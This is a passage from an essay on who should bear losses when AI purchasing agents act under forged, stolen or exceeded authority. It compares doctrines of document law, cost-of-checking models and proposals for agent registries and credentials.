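The US Supreme Court also split over the burden of checking in a 1947 case about a federal crop insurer. The majority held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official lacks authority, even if the limits appear only in published regulations. Justice Jackson dissented, writing that a farmer who read every issue of the *Federal Register* would never have time to plant any crops. His objection is much weaker for a seller whose software can read a chain of grants in milliseconds.

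Protection could take away consumers' defences against paying for a bad purchase, which gives them another reason to oppose it. *Optimality and the Cutoff of Defenses Against Financers of Consumer Sales* sets out both sides of a similar American debate about finance companies that bought consumers' notes. Lenders argued that cutting off these defences lowered the cost of credit by reducing lenders' risk, and that reform would hurt small shops that sold to the poor. Reformers replied that customers suffered when they could not withhold payment, and that protecting them would add little to the cost of credit. The Holder Rule largely adopted the reformers' view.

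Full protection for sellers would also conflict with the customer's right under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act to cancel some purchases made by mistake. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) points out that a contract cannot remove this right, even if the customer accepts terms that make them solely responsible for an AI agent's errors.

### Could a mandate be negotiable?

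The strongest protection would be to make the mandate itself negotiable, so that an honest seller could enforce it despite defects earlier in the chain. But a negotiable instrument must be for a fixed sum, and C's mandate sets only a limit, so the company owes nothing if C buys nothing.

Timing is another obstacle. A buyer of a note is largely protected from problems that nobody could have noticed at the time of purchase. *Provable Authority* treats a grant as a permanent record of what someone authorised, but its validity depends on its status when somebody relies on it. The paper states that the record is not a bearer credential. Making the grant negotiable would undo this design, because a seller could enforce a grant that the company had already cancelled.

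A closed mandate is a better candidate, because it names the seller and a definite amount. If the buying company agreed, its $1,500 debt could take the form of an electronic note, which the seller could sell to a finance company for cash. The finance company could then collect even if the paper did not fit the buying company's printers.

But this would not help with the forged grant, because even a good-faith holder generally cannot collect on a note from someone who neither signed it nor authorised anyone else to sign it. Negotiability would therefore help the seller's financier in a dispute about the goods, but it would not protect the seller in the dispute about authority.

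### Spreading, reducing and imposing losses

Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin, in *A Theory of Loss Allocation for Consumer Payments* (1987), proposed three aims for rules of this kind. The first is to spread a loss by putting it on someone who can absorb it easily. The second is to reduce losses by putting them on whoever can prevent them at the lowest cost, including by inventing better safeguards. The third is to keep down the cost of imposing the loss, which favours simple rules that people can apply without a lawsuit.

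The aims of spreading losses, preventing them and limiting legal costs can conflict. A large payment company can spread the cost of a forged grant more easily than a small shop, but if the company pays for every forgery, the shop has less reason to check. A rule based on how careful each party was may prevent more losses, but applying it could easily cost more in legal fees than the $1,500 at stake. Liability changes behaviour only if people know about it and can respond. That is a reason to limit what consumers can lose, and *Private Disordering*, an article on card fraud, defends the federal caps on their liability.

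Both sides can usually do something to prevent a loss, but no simple rule gives both a full incentive to do it. Schwartz and Scott analyse this problem for stolen goods in *Rethinking the Laws of Good Faith Purchase* (2011). An owner would guard goods properly if he could not recover them after a theft, and a buyer would investigate properly if he had to give up any stolen goods he bought, but the law cannot make both bear the whole loss.

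Splitting the loss equally does not solve this, as Rasmusen notes. Suppose the company could spend $4 on a safeguard that would reduce expected losses by $6. If it bears only half of any loss, the safeguard saves it $3, so it does not buy it. The seller would make the same calculation about its own precautions.

Schwartz and Scott would let owners recover stolen goods only if they had taken reasonable care of them. To keep this standard from being too vague, they would use simple tests instead of a full inquiry into carelessness. For a company with AI agents, the tests might be whether it stored its keys in secure hardware and how quickly it cancelled a stolen key.

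Schwartz and Scott argue that buyers of stolen goods investigate too little partly because the owner may never find them. That reason is weaker for a seller who wants payment, because it has to go to the company and so cannot count on escaping notice.

In an ordinary sale, the parties could agree on a different rule. Rasmusen explains that this works badly with agents because the person who would negotiate the change is the agent whose honesty or competence is in doubt. A clause that C accepts on the company's behalf does little to settle a dispute about whether C had authority to accept anything.

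### When a check is worth making

The effect of cheaper checking is easy to show with a small model. Let L be the loss if an order goes wrong, p the chance of that without a check, and q the chance with one. If the check costs c, it is worth making when

c < (p − q)L

The table applies this to the $1,500 order. The probabilities and costs are invented for illustration, and the wrong paper is assumed to be worthless to the company.

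| Fault | Check | p | q | Saving per order, (p − q)L | Cost, c | Worth making? |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Forged grant | Seller's software verifies the chain | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $1.49 | $0.002 | Yes |
| Forged grant | Seller writes to the company and waits | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $1.49 | $20 | No |
| Wrong paper | Seller's software verifies the chain | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 | $0 | $0.002 | No |
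| Wrong paper | Company's software compares the order with its list of printers | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 | $6.00 | $0.05 | Yes |

Checking by letter is worth the cost only for orders above about $20,200. Below that, it is cheaper to let the seller trust the document and accept an occasional loss. Lord Mansfield drew a similar line between small and large banknotes in *Miller v Race*.

The check costs a fifth of a cent, so it is worth making if it stops one bad order in 750,000. A rule that made the company pay for every forged grant would be wasteful, because the seller could skip the check to save a fifth of a cent and leave the company with an expected loss of $1.50.

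In the wrong-paper case, the seller has nothing useful to check, so making it pay would not prevent any mistakes. The seller could respond only by raising its prices or refusing orders from AI agents. The company should bear these losses because it can avoid most of them for five cents an order.

Sometimes neither side can detect the fault at a reasonable cost. Suppose a thief obtains B's key despite good security in one order in 10,000, causing a $1,500 loss each time. The average loss is 15 cents an order whoever pays, so the best reason for choosing one party over another is its ability to spread the loss. A shop with 100 orders a year would expect one such loss a century, but it could come in the first month. A payment network with ten million orders a year would lose about $1.5 million annually and could recover it with a fee of 15 cents an order.

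Spreading losses this way works less well if many of them happen at once. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) warns of class actions over a single error repeated across thousands or millions of transactions. If a fault in one popular AI model produced 10,000 wrong orders in a day, the losses would total $15 million, and a fund built from 15-cent fees might not cover them.

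The model also leaves out false alarms. Suppose each genuine order wrongly refused costs the seller $100 in lost business. If the software wrongly refuses one order in 100, that adds $1 to the cost of checking each order, which is still less than the $1.49 that checking saves. At one in 50 it adds $2, and the seller would do better not to check. An error rate that high could easily occur while the competing draft standards count the links in a chain differently.

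### Proposals for registration and better records

Several proposals would make checking easier or make it more likely that somebody can pay. They differ on how much new law this requires.

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) argues that existing law alone cannot close the accountability gap that AI agents create, and proposes a register with three levels. Basic registration gives an AI agent a unique identifier. Standard registration gives it a defined legal status and some legal protections, to encourage owners to register. Full registration requires the owner to post a bond (money set aside for claims) and to agree on how to resolve disputes. Werbach expects the information in the register to make insurance possible.

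Unlike better records, a bond addresses the risk that the firm behind C has no money. But one of Werbach's incentives is limited liability, which would protect owners as it now protects shareholders. If C's bond is $1,000 and the seller loses $1,500, the seller could be $500 short unless a court sets the limit aside.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose certifying AI agents to settle a different dispute, over whether a website may shut out the agents its customers use. Under their proposal, a site could not refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but could still refuse one that failed requirements such as security and a clear record of authorisation. In their economic model, if users have an unconditional right to delegate, providers invest too little in safety because they do not bear all the harm their agents may cause. The same reasoning would support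 protecting a seller only when it relies on a certified agent, although their model concerns access to accounts, not unpaid bills.

Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and the law professor David Hoffman think the market will not produce the necessary legal infrastructure by itself. According to AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, they expect courts to apply doctrines not designed for AI agents, with costly and unpredictable results. They want the organisations building this kind of commerce to agree on better arrangements before that happens.

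The association has since helped launch an open standard for recording the terms of a deal. AAA-ICDR's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that an AI agent retrieves the seller's terms before it commits, and that the payment record then includes a hash of those terms. Either side can later use the hash to prove which terms applied. The association sells dispute resolution, so it stands to gain if more contracts name a method of resolving disputes.

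Good evidence of the terms does not show that C had authority to accept them. Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* acknowledges this and finds no binding legal authority on whether a principal is bound when its AI agent buys under terms that the seller has merely published. A signed acceptance would help a seller who relies on apparent authority but would not settle the question.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design. It argues that current protocols have a "legal attribution gap": they can show that an AI agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. The proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would register every AI agent to an identified person or organisation. Each agent would also have a "smart legal instrument", a set of legal terms that software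 checks before the agent acts, taking into account the law in force at that moment.

AULA could stop C's $2,200 order and would tell the seller which firm was behind C. Stopping an order for the wrong paper would be harder, because somebody would first have to write a term about the company's printers. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits and practical testing as an open question. A seller dealing with an unregistered AI agent would gain only a clearer reason to refuse the order.

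GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) takes the opposite view of the law, arguing that existing law can already allocate responsibility but that people lack a practical way to prove who authorised what. GLEIF, the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, oversees a worldwide system of identification codes for companies. The paper proposes a credential that would link an AI agent to a verified company through an identified officer, such as a treasurer. A separate record would set out what the AI agent may do.

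GLEIF would benefit if every AI agent needed a credential based on GLEIF's codes, but others share its opinion of the law. It cites the legal scholar Chris Reed, who thinks contracts should normally settle questions about an AI agent's authority.

A court has to decide the case, and existing law can produce an answer, but evidence alone does not determine what that answer should be. In the Virginia dispute over the borrowed signature page, nobody doubted what Camacho had done, and the result still depended on one word missing from a statute. Better evidence would reduce disputes about facts, but legislators and judges would still have to choose between innocent parties.

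### Four old rules applied to the purchase

Four rules from the law of documents could guide that choice. None was written for AI agents, so the results in the table are analogies. They assume that the company at the top of the chain is a business and that the seller is honest.

| Rule | Forged grant to C | Thief uses a copy of C's token | C exceeds its limit | C orders the wrong paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
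| Common-law forgery rule | Seller pays | Company for a bearer token, seller for a key-bound one | No answer | No answer |
| Geneva rule | Company, if the chain looks complete | Company | Seller if the limit was visible, otherwise company | Company |
| Entrusted-employee rule | Seller, unless a firm the company trusted made the forgery | Seller, unless the company was careless | Company, less a share if the seller was careless | Company |
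| Power-of-attorney rule | Company, if the chain appears to carry an independent certificate | Unclear | Company, unless the seller knew of the limit | Company |

The common-law forgery rule gives sellers a reason to verify each grant, which works well when verification is easy. It works badly when a thief signs with B's real key, because a seller who checks everything will find nothing wrong and still bear the loss, while the firm that failed to protect the key may pay nothing. The rule also doesn't cover misuse of genuine authority, which falls under agency law.

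Under the Geneva rule, the seller would have to look for gaps in the chain, and the company would have a strong reason to protect its keys and choose partners who protect theirs. A forged signature on paper can fool anyone who reads it, but a seller can detect a false digital signature by checking it, and a court might call failure to check gross negligence. In that case, the rule would protect sellers mainly against stolen keys, which they cannot detect. But it would also make the company pay for a spliced chain, because every signature in it is genuine.

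The entrusted-employee rule encourages a business to supervise the software it relies on. It gives the most sensible answer when the wrong paper is ordered, because the company can check orders against its needs and the seller cannot. The rule is harder to justify further down the chain, because the company did not choose C. The law could make each firm responsible for the next one it appoints, but the seller would then have to pursue firms it has never dealt with.

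The power-of-attorney rule would make it valuable to have an independent body certify each chain, as a notary certifies a signature. That could help the registers that Werbach and others propose. But the rule protects anyone who does not actually know of a problem, so a seller might be better off not checking. It is also hard to say whether a seller "knows" of a $1,500 limit that its software received but no employee read. And because the rule concerns trust in a document rather than in the person who presents it, the result is unclear when a thief poses as C.

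### Protecting sellers who check

No single rule handles all four failures well, but parts of the rules can be combined. A business could be bound when the seller ran a standard check of the chain, found no fault and acted honestly. A seller who skipped the check would bear any loss the check would have prevented. This resembles the rule on agreed security procedures for business bank transfers. It is also consistent with Rasmusen's point that both sides take proper care only if the rule depends on how careful they were.

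In the model, the seller would spend a fifth of a cent on each order. Forgeries that passed the check would cost the company about 1.5 cents an order, which it could reduce by guarding its keys and limiting how far its authority can be passed on. The company would also pay for the wrong paper, because it is the party able to prevent that mistake.

The company could fairly object that a key stolen from B's firm might bind it to a stranger. A register would partly meet this objection. *The Riddle of the Good Faith Purchaser* (Crawford, 2024) proposes that where a register exists for some kind of goods, an owner should defeat an honest buyer only if the owner had registered the goods. By analogy, a company that published a list of the firms allowed to use its authority would owe nothing on an order from an unlisted firm, while a company that published no list would bear the risk of such orders.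 The list might reveal the company's suppliers to competitors, so some companies would prefer to pay for an occasional fraud.

This approach should not apply to consumers without changes. Someone using a shopping assistant on a phone cannot audit anyone's key storage or publish a list of approved firms. A cap like the one on card fraud would limit their losses, with the payment provider or the assistant's provider bearing the rest, and they would keep their right to complain about the goods.

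Small sellers need some allowance too. A check that costs a large retailer a fifth of a cent may be impossible for a shop whose website does not support it, or for any seller with no reliable way to find the company's public key. The duty to check therefore makes sense only once payment providers build the check into software that shops already use. Until then, a seller who cannot check can ask someone at the company to confirm a large order, and can either accept the risk on a small one or refuse it.
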